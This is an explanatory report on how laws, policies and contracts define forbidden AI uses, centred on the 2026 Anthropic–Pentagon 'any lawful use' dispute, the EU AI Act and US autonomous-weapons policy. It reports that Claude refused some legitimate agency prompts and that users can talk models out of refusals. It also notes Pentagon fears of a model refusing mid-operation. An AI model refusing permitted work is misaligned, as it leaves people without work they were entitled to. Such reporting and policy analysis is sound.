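# Legal definitions of AI red lines and the power of governments to compel the lawful use of AI systems

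## What is an AI red line, and what does "any lawful use" mean?

An AI red line is a category of use that a law, an official policy, a contract or a developer's own rules forbid altogether, however useful a particular instance might be. Candidates include weapons that kill without human control and mass surveillance. Most AI rules instead allow a use on certain conditions, such as prior testing or human review.

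In September 2025 more than 200 prominent people and over 50 organisations signed the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, which urges governments to reach an international agreement by the end of 2026. It names dangers ranging from engineered pandemics to mass unemployment, but leaves governments to work out which uses to forbid. The World Economic Forum's *AI red lines* (2025) says a red line should be clear, obviously justified and the same everywhere, and acknowledges that several of its own examples fall short. "No advising on weapons of mass destruction", for instance, is difficult to define because what counts as effective advice depends on who is asking and what they already know.

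The Forum's contributors also separate unacceptable uses from unacceptable behaviours. A use is something people do with a system, such as running video surveillance on a crowd, and the law usually deals with it by punishing violators afterwards. A behaviour is something the system itself must not do, such as spying through webcams to help with an otherwise legitimate request, and preventing it may take design rules before release. The legal fights of 2026 have mostly been about uses. They began when Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, refused to let the US Department of Defense use Claude for two purposes. (The department, or the Pentagon, has also gone by the name Department of War since September 2025.)

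### Four places to write a red line

A statute is the most durable place for a red line. Only the legislature can change it, and it binds people who never agreed to it. Regulators, prosecutors and courts enforce it, and a breach can bring fines, an injunction or, if the legislature allows it, prison. The European Union's AI Act is the best-known example. According to *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, its bans include public social scoring and certain kinds of real-time biometric identification, and national authorities can fine those who break them. The Act does not cover military and national-security uses.

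Executive policy is easier to write and to undo. The main American example is Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapon systems, which the department can revise without Congress. The department enforces it through the chain of command. A programme may fail a review or an officer may face discipline, but people outside the department generally cannot go to court over a breach. Little else restricts autonomous weapons in the US. *Who sets the limits of artificial intelligence in the military sphere*, a commentary by the law firm ECIJA, cites the Congressional Research Service, which advises US lawmakers, for the point that no federal law prohibits them.

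In a contract, two parties can agree on a limit that no legislature has considered. Neither can change it alone, and either can enforce it by ending the relationship or suing for breach. The people it protects usually have no part in agreeing, changing or enforcing it. For example, someone whose movements an agency tracks in breach of a supplier's terms has no claim under those terms and may never learn of them. A contractual limit also covers only one supplier's product, so a buyer who dislikes it can use another supplier. For such reasons, Tillipman (2026), in *Military AI Policy by Contract*, calls the American reliance on "regulation by contract" profoundly inadequate, and Rosen (2026), in *The Pentagon-Anthropic dispute reflects governance failures*, argues that contracts cannot replace a proper framework for governing military AI.

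The developer's own rules are the fourth place, and they come in two forms that work differently. The first is a usage policy, a set of published conditions on what customers may do with a model. The developer writes it alone and can revise it for new customers, but once a customer accepts it, it operates much like a contract. On an ordinary commercial service, the developer can also watch for violations and intervene, but it may be unable to do so on government systems. According to the undisputed facts in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the policy covering the Pentagon's use of Claude is "a purely contractual limit". Anthropic cannot see the department's prompts. The version of Claude for national-security users has a monitor that records a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic has no access to the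 scores and the monitor cannot intervene.

A trained refusal is a model's tendency, produced by training, to decline a request. It takes effect at the moment of use, whatever the contract allows. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public-health agency, was using the general commercial version of Claude, and the model refused some of its staff's prompts. Anthropic then worked with the government and outside partners to make the model suit the agency's work. Changing a refusal after deployment takes time. The court found that deployed Claude models are static and that altering one means training a replacement. Users can sometimes talk a model out of refusing, which breaks no law unless the use itself is illegal. Refusals can still have legal consequences for the company that trained the model. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion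 Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) recounts that an appeals court accepted Claude's refusals at one agency as part of the evidence that the model posed a risk to the Pentagon.

### How American legal sources rank

The Constitution is the highest law in the US, followed by the statutes that Congress passes. Statutes give agencies the power to write regulations, which bind both the agency and the public until the agency formally amends them. Directives, memoranda and strategies are a department's instructions to its own staff. Contracts bind only those who sign them and cannot authorise what a statute forbids, but they can forbid more than the law does, which is why a supplier might write a red line into one.

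A rule's legal rank determines how easily an official can set it aside. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, issued the AI strategy memorandum of the Department of War (2026), in which he ordered a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" with authority to "waive non-statutory requirements". Such a board could waive a limit on military AI that exists only in a directive, but not one in a statute.

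### What the term changes

"Any lawful use", also written "all lawful purposes", is a contract term that lets the government use a model for any purpose the law does not forbid. If an agency proposes a new use and the supplier objects under a contract with red lines, the question is whether the use falls into a forbidden category. Under "any lawful use", the supplier has already consented unless some law prohibits the use. This is true even if no law prohibits it only because Congress never considered the matter.

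In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), describes how the US government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Each record reveals little, but an AI system can automatically combine millions of them into a picture of any person's life, and do this for everyone at once. If every purchase is lawful and no rule covers combining the records, a supplier bound by "any lawful use" has no ground to object, whereas one whose contract rules out mass domestic surveillance would.

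Autonomous weapons raise a second difficulty, which is what counts as law. Astral Codex Ten's *All Lawful Use* distinguishes the statutes that govern armed force in general from the rules specific to autonomous weapons, which, as far as its writers know, exist only as Pentagon policy. A use that violates a directive but no statute or regulation may still be "lawful" in the strict sense. A contract can address this by referring to policy as well as law. OpenAI's terms with the Pentagon, quoted in In re Arkansas' *On AI Red Lines in Defense Contracts*, say the system will not independently direct autonomous weapons where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". But the Pentagon writes that policy, so it can change the limit unless the contract fixes the version in force at signing.

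Dorf on Law's *Thanks to Anthropic for Exposing the Trump/Hegseth Plans for Mass Surveillance* (2026) sets out the argument that mass surveillance is already unlawful, and that autonomous weapons under present conditions would protect civilians so poorly that they probably violate international law. A contract for "any lawful purpose" therefore arguably excludes both uses already, which makes an express exception look redundant. An express ban still helps when the parties disagree about the law, because it gives the supplier something to point to before a court rules. An agency's own lawyers are the first to judge whether a use is legal, often in secret, and a court may not see the question for years, if ever. It also matters which law the parties have in mind. Tech Policy Press' *AI and the Dangerous Fiction of All Lawful Use* warns that using the term as a universal standard for governments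 risks widespread violations of international human rights and humanitarian law.

### The dispute from July 2025 to March 2026

- 14 July 2025: the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, or CDAO (2025), announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's agreement ran for two years. The department accepted the company's usage restrictions at the time.
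- Autumn 2025: during talks about putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's internal AI platform, the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them and kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans.
- 9 January 2026: Hegseth's strategy memorandum called for models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". He gave the department 180 days, until early July, to put "any lawful use" language into every contract through which it buys AI services.
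- 24 February: Hegseth met Amodei and set a deadline of 5 p.m. on 27 February. If Anthropic still refused, the Pentagon would designate it a supply chain risk, an official finding that a supplier endangers government systems. Alternatively, he said, it might use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 statute that lets the president direct private industry for national defence, to compel supply without the restrictions.
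- 26 February: Amodei publicly refused. The company was not walking away from the talks, as O'Brien (2026), in *Dario Amodei says he cannot in good conscience bow to Pentagon's demands*, reported.
- 27 February: at 3:47 p.m., more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for the Pentagon and others. Hegseth followed with an order that no military contractor do any business with the company. The same day OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon, supposedly subject to the same two restrictions, according to Reason's *Anthropic Labeled a Supply Chain Risk, Banned from Federal Government Contracts* (2026).
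- 4 March: Anthropic received the formal designation, dated the day before. That morning Emil Michael, the under secretary who had led the negotiations, emailed Amodei about a new draft contract: "I think we are very close here."
- 9 March: Anthropic sued in two courts, because the Pentagon had relied on two separate exclusion statutes. One case went to the federal appeals court in Washington, the other to a district court in California.

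The two courts have since reached opposite results under the two statutes. On 18 November, the government asked the full appeals court not to rehear the Washington case (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

### What each side argued

In a January speech, reproduced in Hendrix's *How to Think About the Anthropic-Pentagon Dispute* (2026), Hegseth said that responsible AI in his department means accurate systems that operate "within the laws governing the activities of the department". On this view, the law already sets the limits, and a company that adds its own is taking a decision that belongs to officials who answer to the public. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that filed a brief for the government, argues that a supplier that can withhold, alter or attach conditions to a critical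 technology creates an operational danger even if it has no wish to do harm. The Pentagon also argued that military missions are too legally complicated for categorical bans, as Opinio Juris' *The Pentagon/Anthropic Clash Over Military AI Guardrails* (2026) summarises. Its gravest worry was that a model might refuse to cooperate in the middle of an operation and that people would die as a result.

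At the February meeting Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said that other suppliers had never raised them and "would never hold any veto power over" the department. How far Anthropic sought a veto is in dispute. Michael says that at a meeting on 4 December 2025 the company's leaders said the Pentagon would have to telephone them, in real time, for an exception to a red line. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found no evidence that Anthropic wanted any say over operations beyond its usage policy, and it was undisputed that the company could not switch off or alter a model already in use. Michael still has a point about exceptions, because if a ban can be lifted only when the supplier agrees, the supplier decides the hard cases, and an officer who means to honour the contract has to wait for the answer.

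Anthropic did not claim a general right to judge military operations. Amodei wrote that the department, "not private companies, makes military decisions", and that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. Its terms for the Pentagon already permitted offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. He objected to mass domestic surveillance as incompatible with democratic values, and argued that where it is legal, this is only because the law "has not yet caught up" with AI. He objected to fully autonomous weapons on technical grounds, writing that the models of early 2026 were "simply not reliable enough" to choose and attack targets with no human involved, and that the necessary safeguards did not exist. He offered joint research on reliability, which the Pentagon had not accepted, and said Anthropic would help the department move to another supplier if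 it preferred one. He called the two threats contradictory, since one treated Anthropic as a security risk and the other treated Claude as essential to national security.

New legislation could answer Amodei's first objection, at least in part. Better models and proper oversight could answer his second, and he acknowledged that fully autonomous weapons "may prove critical for our national defense". The limit on weapons is therefore closer to temporary than permanent, and a buyer could reasonably ask what evidence would lift it and who would judge that evidence.

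The wording of the two limits was loose as well. Amodei defined fully autonomous weapons as those that take humans out of the loop entirely and automate selecting and engaging targets. He gave examples of mass domestic surveillance but no threshold for when surveillance becomes mass surveillance. Anthropic's complaint used different phrases, "lethal autonomous warfare" and "surveillance of Americans en masse". A commentator in Lawfare who supported the lawsuit and called the government's action a gross abuse still advised the company that its red lines "need some refinement".

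## Which uses of AI do laws and official policies name as prohibited?

Legislators who ban AI uses outright have the same trouble with wording that Anthropic had, and they usually exempt armies and intelligence services. The most detailed attempt is Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act, a 2024 regulation that applies directly in every member state. It bans ten practices, eight from 2 February 2025 and two from 2 December 2026.

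### The European Union's ten bans

The eight original bans, in the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu, cover:

- manipulating people through subliminal or deceptive techniques, where this impairs their ability to make an informed decision and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm
- exploiting someone's age, disability or social or economic situation to distort their behaviour, with the same requirement of significant harm
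- social scoring, which means rating people over time by their behaviour or personality, where the score brings unfavourable treatment in an unrelated setting or treatment out of proportion to what they did
- predicting whether a person will commit a crime solely from profiling or personality traits
- building or enlarging face-recognition databases by untargeted scraping of images from the internet or CCTV
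- inferring people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons
- sorting individuals by biometric data, such as facial features, to infer their race, political opinions, union membership, religion or sexual orientation, with an exception for categorising biometric data in law enforcement
- live biometric identification by the police in public places, typically face recognition on street cameras, unless it is strictly necessary for one of three aims

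Almost every prohibition in Article 5 has a qualifier that leaves part of the practice outside the ban. The manipulation ban covers a distorting "effect" as well as a distorting "objective", so it does not require intent, but it does require significant harm, which the Act leaves undefined. The crime-prediction ban is limited by the word "solely". It excludes tools that help an officer weigh verifiable facts already linking someone to an offence and, according to the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), forecasts of where crimes will happen. The emotion ban applies only in workplaces and educational institutions, so Article 5 does not prevent a shop from using AI to read its customers' moods. The guidelines help with many of these questions, but they are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the words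 mean.

The ban on live identification has the most elaborate exceptions. Police may use live identification to search for missing people and for victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, or to counter an imminent threat to life or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack. They may also use it to find a suspect in a listed crime that carries a maximum sentence of at least four years. The system may only confirm the identity of a specific person the police are looking for. The member state must first have passed a law allowing such use, and the police must assess the effect on fundamental rights and get approval from a judge or an independent authority. In an emergency they can start without approval if they ask for it within 24 hours. If approval is refused, they must stop at once and delete the data and results.

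These rules apply only to live identification. AlgorithmWatch, a European advocacy group, objects that Article 5 does not cover retrospective identification, in which police run recorded footage through the same software, and that suspicion of any crime is enough to justify this use. The Act classifies remote biometric identification as "high-risk", which imposes conditions instead of a ban, and the EU has postponed the high-risk rules for this category until 2 December 2027.

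Under the guidelines, an employer that uses AI to read its staff's emotions breaks the law whether or not the supplier's terms prohibit this. The supplier has its own duties, which also apply to companies outside Europe if they sell into the EU or if people use their systems' output there. The maximum fine for breaking Article 5 is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with a lower cap for small firms. A year after the bans took effect, the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* found that no authority had announced any action under Article 5, and that responsibility for enforcing it was spread across many national bodies.

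### The 2026 amendment

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added two EU bans in July 2026. One covers AI systems that produce realistic intimate or sexually explicit images, video or audio of an identifiable person without their explicit consent. The other covers child sexual abuse material, with an exception for people who have a legal defence under national law, such as police gathering evidence or testers checking whether a system complies.

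General-purpose image generators can produce such material although nobody built them for it, so a ban based only on a system's intended purpose would not have covered them. The amendment therefore sets separate tests for the company that supplies a system and the person or organisation that uses it. A supplier breaks the law if producing the material is the system's purpose, or if the material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards against it. A user breaks the law only by setting out to make the material, so an accidental result does not count.

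The amendment's preamble lists training a model to refuse as one possible safeguard. A supplier of an image generator may now need such refusals to stay within the law in Europe, whereas Claude's refusals at another agency counted against Anthropic in the Pentagon dispute. The preamble leaves some room for judgement, since safeguards only have to be reasonable for the particular system and in line with the state of the art. A supplier of freely downloadable models, for example, has fewer ways to correct misuse than one that runs its own website.

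The amendment also gave the AI Office, part of the European Commission, exclusive power to enforce the Act for most AI systems built on a general-purpose model when the same company or group develops both. For a large chatbot, this replaces several national regulators with one, which can inspect premises, order changes and impose fines.

### When a military system is outside the Act

Under Article 2(3) of the EU AI Act, none of the Act's bans applies to a system that people supply or use "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". This exclusion depends on the purpose, not on who is acting, so it covers a private contractor doing intelligence work for a state but not a soldier using AI for a civilian task.

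*Recital 24* of the EU's AI Act, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, gives two reasons for excluding military and national security uses from the Act. It describes public international law as the better framework for lethal force, and it cites the EU's treaties, under which national security remains the sole responsibility of each member state. The first reason depends on international law having suitable rules for AI weapons. The second concerns who has the power to legislate, so it would hold even if no member state had any rules.

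The same passage covers systems that serve more than one purpose. If a company builds a face-recognition system for an army and nobody else uses it, the Act does not apply. If the police then borrow it for a week to look for a suspect, the Act applies to that use, and the police must make sure the system complies. If the company sells the system for both defence and policing from the start, the company must comply, but the army's use for defence is still outside the Act. If an intelligence agency buys a system designed for civilian customers, the agency's use of it for national security is also outside the Act, whether or not the system is modified.

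A general-purpose model would fall under that last case. A European defence ministry could adopt a commercial chatbot whose supplier must otherwise obey Article 5, and use it for defence in ways that Article 5 would forbid a city council. A supplier that objected would need a contractual limit, as Anthropic did, because the Act would not help it.

The exclusion's scope depends on the meaning of "national security", which the Act does not define. The Court of Justice has described it as protecting the essential functions of the state and the fundamental interests of society, including against terrorism. The court has also held that road safety and the administration of justice do not qualify. The European Commission concludes that the Act always covers police work, even when the aim is public security, and always covers the work of Europol and Frontex, the EU's police and border agencies.

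Counterterrorism can fall inside or outside the Act's scope. A police force that wants to use live face recognition to stop an attack needs a national law and a judge's approval under Article 5. The Act requires neither of a domestic intelligence service pursuing the same suspect for the same reason, although national law may. A member state could therefore avoid the Act's conditions by giving the job to its intelligence service.

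An analysis on Verfassungsblog, a site for constitutional lawyers, argues that the exclusion may not hold as written, because Article 2(3) departs from the Court's earlier decisions and because national and public security are hard to separate in practice. The Court has ruled that a government cannot make EU law inapplicable merely by taking a measure in the name of national security. But those rulings concerned other legislation, and here the legislature wrote the exclusion into the Act itself. Until a suitable case reaches the Court, intelligence services have little reason to treat Article 5 as binding.

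### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation with 46 member states that is separate from the EU, has written a treaty on AI that bans no use by name. The treaty, called the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, asks governments to assess whether some uses are so incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law that they need a moratorium or a ban, and leaves the decision to them.

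Article 3 of the Council of Europe's convention excludes national defence from its scope. For national security, a state "shall not be required to apply" the convention to activities that protect its national security interests, on the understanding that it respects international law, including human-rights law, and its own democratic institutions. A government could still choose to apply the convention to its intelligence services. But the opt-out covers any activity "related to" national security interests, while the EU's AI Act exempts a system only if it is used "exclusively" for exempt purposes such as national security. The convention's opt-out would therefore probably include many dual-use systems that the Act covers.

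Critics called the AI convention's national security exemption too generous. Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) describes it as a blanket exemption. During the negotiations, non-governmental organisations pointed out that the European Convention on Human Rights has no such exemption, in a statement on the website of ECNL, a European centre for non-profit law. The European Convention lets governments restrict some rights for national security, but each restriction must have a basis in law and be necessary and proportionate. The critics are right about this difference, though the exemption does less harm in Europe than elsewhere. European intelligence services that are exempt from the AI convention are still subject to the European Convention and the court in Strasbourg that enforces it. The United States signed the AI convention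 in September 2024 but is not subject to the European Convention or its court.

The convention is also not yet in force. Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, from the Dutch government's treaty database, lists 21 signatories as of October 2026 but only one of the five ratifications required, by the EU on 15 May 2026. The EU has declared that it will apply the convention to private companies through the AI Act, so ratifying it added no new ban there.

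### Federal law in the United States

No federal statute appears to contain a general list of AI uses prohibited to the American government. The Constitution, discrimination laws and surveillance statutes apply to an agency's use of AI as they would to its use of any other tool. The rules Congress has written specifically for AI mostly cover procurement, reporting and research.

The US Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, including images made with AI. It exempts lawfully authorised work by law-enforcement and intelligence agencies. Unlike the EU's new ban, it does not cover generating the images.

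Section 1638 of the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) for 2025, the annual defence policy law, states Congress's policy that the use of AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards". It gives as an example the principle of requiring "positive human actions" to carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. This is the closest federal law comes to a red line for military AI, but it is weak. The section uses "should" rather than "shall", has no penalty, and leaves open how much an AI system may do before the human acts. A system that detects an attack, assesses it and recommends a response within minutes might leave the required human action in place and still largely determine it. Bills now before Congress would go further by prohibiting AI from making a launch decision.

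The executive branch had earlier made the commitment in stronger terms. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Pentagon promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and executing a president's decision to start or end the use of nuclear weapons. The word "informing" covers the warning and assessment stages, which the statute leaves vague. But the review is only policy, so a later administration can replace it.

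The Office of Management and Budget, which oversees federal administration, issued memorandum M-25-21 for civilian agencies in April 2025. Under the memorandum, agencies must test, monitor and maintain human oversight of "high-impact" uses of AI, and must stop any use that cannot meet those conditions. It does not prohibit any category of use in advance, and it does not apply to national security systems.

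### The 2024 list for national-security agencies

For about a year and a half, the United States did have a list of forbidden uses for its defence and intelligence agencies. President Biden issued National Security Memorandum 25 in October 2024, and with it came the White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024). The framework told agencies not to use AI with the "intent or purpose" of doing any of nine things:

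- profiling, targeting or tracking people based solely on their exercise of constitutional and other legal rights
- unlawfully suppressing free speech or the right to a lawyer
- unlawfully disadvantaging people because of traits such as race, sex, religion or disability
- inferring someone's emotional state without a lawful and justified reason
- inferring someone's religion, race, sexual orientation or political identity from biometric data alone
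- estimating civilian casualties before a strike without rigorous testing and trained human oversight
- making the final decision on a person's immigration status
- circulating intelligence reports based solely on AI output without a sufficient warning to the reader
- removing the human from actions critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons

The framework bound the agencies that the European instruments leave out, and several of its bans resemble entries in Article 5. It still would not have secured either of Anthropic's two limits. The ban on tracking people applied only where their exercise of rights was the sole reason, so a programme that collected everybody's movements to find foreign agents could have been allowed. The framework did not prohibit autonomous weapons as such, and Directive 3000.09 imposed conditions on them rather than a ban. Some of the framework's bans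 covered only what was already unlawful.

The list is almost certainly no longer in force. President Trump replaced Biden's National Security Memorandum 25 with the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026) dates to 6 June. The new memorandum rescinds the old one "and associated guidance". That phrase almost certainly covers the framework, which came out with the old memorandum and existed to carry it out, although the new memorandum does not name it and one could argue that a separately published document survives until someone expressly withdraws it. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum Removing Guardrails on AI*, from the privacy group Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), treats the framework as gone and criticizes the new memorandum for offering no equivalent.

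NSPM-11 contains one prohibition. National-security agencies may not develop or use AI to censor free speech, "embed ideological bias, or conduct unauthorized or unlawful surveillance activities". The limit on surveillance adds very little to existing law, since an agency with legal authority for a programme is by definition not conducting unlawful surveillance. "Unauthorized" could add something if it means that a named official must approve each programme, but the memorandum does not explain the term. It defines eleven terms, including "steerability" and "chain of command", but not "censor", "ideological bias" or "surveillance". The memorandum makes commanders and agency heads responsible for compliance and gives nobody outside the government a right to enforce it.

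The memorandum may lead to more detailed rules. It ordered a new policy on AI in national security systems and a classified annex, both within 90 days, or by early September. If the annex contains a new list of forbidden uses, the public and suppliers without the right clearance will not be able to see which uses the government has ruled out for itself.

### State laws

Several states have gone further than Congress in prohibiting uses of AI. The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since 1 January 2026, bans some uses for everyone and others only for government.

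Texas law prohibits developing or deploying an AI system that intentionally aims to encourage people to harm themselves, harm others or commit crimes. It also prohibits developing or deploying one with the intent to discriminate unlawfully, or with the sole intent of infringing constitutional rights. Proof that a system treats one group worse than another does not by itself establish intent to discriminate. Sole intent is even harder to prove, because a developer can nearly always point to another purpose.

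The Act's bans on government uses of AI resemble Europe's. State and local bodies may not use AI for social scoring that leads to unjustified or disproportionate treatment, or to unfavourable treatment in an unrelated setting. They also may not use AI to identify individuals from biometric data, or from images gathered online, without consent. But the ban on identification applies only if gathering the data or images would infringe a right the person already has under the Constitution or another law. Like the surveillance clause in NSPM-11, it makes the rule clearer and perhaps adds an enforcer, but it doesn't create a new right. Only the state attorney general can sue under the Act, after giving the offender 60 days to fix the violation.

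The EU's ban on social scoring covers both public bodies and private companies, and applies based on the score's effects. The Texas ban applies only to public bodies, and only if they intend to assign a score. A welfare office whose fraud detector unintentionally worked like a social score might therefore violate the EU ban but not the Texas one.

Montana also passed limits on government use of AI in 2025, including a ban on using it to manipulate people's behaviour. Neither Montana nor Texas can impose such limits on the Pentagon or federal intelligence agencies. The Texas Act defines a governmental entity as a unit of the state or its subdivisions, and the Constitution generally bars states from regulating the federal government's operations.

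### The instruments compared

| Instrument | What it bans | Key undefined word | Are defence and intelligence bodies bound? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 5 (original text) | Eight practices, including social scoring, untargeted face scraping and most live biometric identification by police | "Significant" harm | No, for uses exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes |
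| EU AI Act, 2026 amendment | Non-consensual intimate material and child sexual abuse material | "Reasonable and adequate" safeguards | No, under the same exclusion |
| Council of Europe convention (not in force) | Nothing by name | "National security interests" | Defence is outside its scope; states may leave out national security |
| US Take It Down Act (2025) | Publishing intimate images without consent, including AI-made ones | "Lawfully authorized" activity | Lawfully authorised intelligence work is exempt |
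| NDAA for 2025, section 1638 | Nothing; it states a policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards | "Integrity" | Yes, as policy without a penalty |
| 2024 national-security framework | Nine uses, including tracking people solely for exercising their rights | "Solely" | Yes, until its apparent repeal in June 2026 |
| NSPM-11 (2026) | Censorship, ideological bias, and unauthorised or unlawful surveillance | "Unauthorized" | Yes, but outsiders cannot enforce it |
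| Texas AI governance act | For everyone, certain intentional harms; for state and local government, social scoring and some biometric identification | "Social score" | No federal body is bound |

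## What do current rules say about autonomous weapons?

The United States has no federal ban on autonomous weapons. Its main rules on them are in Directive 3000.09, which some AI contracts also cite. The current public version, the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), replaced one from 2012. Michael Horowitz, the official who presented it to reporters, said it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", according to Breaking Defense (2023).

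### How the directive classifies weapons

The directive defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator", where "engage" means attack. This includes weapons that an operator can watch and override, which the directive calls "operator-supervised".

A semi-autonomous weapon system is intended to attack only individual targets, or "specific target groups", that an operator has selected. A specific target group has to be a discrete set of things, such as one particular formation of enemy tanks, and not a type of target. A missile sent to find and destroy any tank of a certain model is therefore autonomous.

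Semi-autonomous weapons may find, track and identify possible targets, decide when to fire, and steer themselves to the target on their own. Homing missiles that lock on only after launch, when nobody is guiding them, count as semi-autonomous if crews follow tactics that maximize the chance that the missile's sensor will detect only the chosen targets when it switches on. Because the definition depends on what a weapon is "intended" to do, the same missile can count as semi-autonomous or autonomous.

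The directive applies only to the Defense Department. *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed*, from Harvard's International Human Rights Clinic, points out that it does not cover the CIA, which has used armed drones abroad, or law enforcement and border control. Within the department, it exempts cyber capabilities, mines, unarmed vehicles and systems that are not weapons.

### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

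Both kinds of weapon must let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This rule governs the weapon's design and does not require a person to approve each attack. The directive doesn't define "appropriate". For a missile defence system, the appropriate level might be a captain's decision to switch it on.

The Arms Control Association and Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the department for leaving the term unclear when it revised the directive. According to an annotated edition from CNAS (2023), a Washington defence think tank, the wording has not changed since the first version and has been central to the American position in UN talks. One reason to keep it vague is that a stricter rule, such as requiring human approval of every shot, would prohibit defences against missiles that arrive faster than people can react. But the vagueness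 would also make it hard to show that anyone had broken the rule. One expert told Small Wars Journal that "ambiguity serves the interest of those deploying these systems".

The department must also test weapons under realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts. A weapon must complete its attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or get instructions from the operator. Its controls must be understandable to operators and include a clear way to turn functions off. Any AI in the weapon must comply with the department's ethical principles and its strategy for responsible AI.

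The Pentagon does not always follow its own guidance on responsible AI. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's watchdog, surveyed officials in charge of ten of more than 300 AI weapon and tool projects. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), four said their project's requirements did not match the guidelines, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment. Most had taken at least first steps, and some projects were at an early stage. Ten projects are too few to show how common the problem is. But the office that helps teach the guidelines had filled only three of its ten posts by February 2026, and the department was unlikely to fill the rest.

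### Which weapons need senior approval

The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve an autonomous weapon before it enters formal development. Emil Michael, who led the talks with Anthropic, holds the research post. The weapon must go through a second review before the military puts it into use, with the under secretary for acquisition in Michael's place. The reviewers check, among other things, that the design accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets, and that the military can reprogram the weapon quickly if it misbehaves.

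An approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, targets or surroundings change so much that the earlier approval no longer covers it. Replacing an approved drone's targeting software with a language model would probably require a new review.

Four kinds of weapon do not need senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons that have no autonomous mode
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles with people in them against sudden or mass attacks, and that select only "materiel" targets, meaning equipment
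- operator-supervised weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles or vessels, also against materiel targets
- autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, such as some forms of electronic attack

These weapons still need testing, a legal review and a design that allows for human judgment.

The deputy secretary of defence can waive the senior review "in cases of urgent military need", which the directive does not define. Any of the four officials who take part in the reviews can ask for a waiver. A waiver does not remove the separate requirements for testing and legal review.

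The public cannot tell how strict the reviews are or whether reviewers have rejected any weapons. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) describes a reporter asking the department for months how it was carrying out the reviews. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reported that, as of June 2026, the department had still disclosed little about which weapons had gone through the process.

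### The revision ordered in 2026

The department can change the directive without a vote in Congress, and in June 2026 President Trump ordered a revision. The White House memorandum NSPM-11 gave the defence secretary 90 days to update the directive and required him to review it every year after that. The update was to ensure the "deliberate adoption" of AI systems that respect the chain of command. The update also had to fit the memorandum's general policy, which calls for reliable and controllable AI but also for "eliminating unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment".

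Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat from Arizona, objected to the pace. Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth that any update that weakened safeguards or disrupted reviews would risk friendly fire and civilian deaths. He also warned that an adversary might trigger such an incident by manipulating a hastily fielded weapon, to get an ally to restrict American access to its bases. He asked how the new text would prevent this and whether the department had briefed allies on autonomous weapons in their territory.

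The deadline passed in early September, but the department does not appear to have published a revision by early December, so outsiders have only the 2023 text to go by. Congress may also intervene. The Senate's draft defence bill for 2027 contains rules on autonomous weapons and, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, the House version would tell the Pentagon to update the directive.

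### What the law of armed conflict requires anyway

The law of armed conflict applies regardless of the directive. It requires those who plan and carry out attacks to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid civilian harm out of proportion to the military gain, and take feasible precautions to protect civilians. People and states remain responsible for these duties when they use AI.

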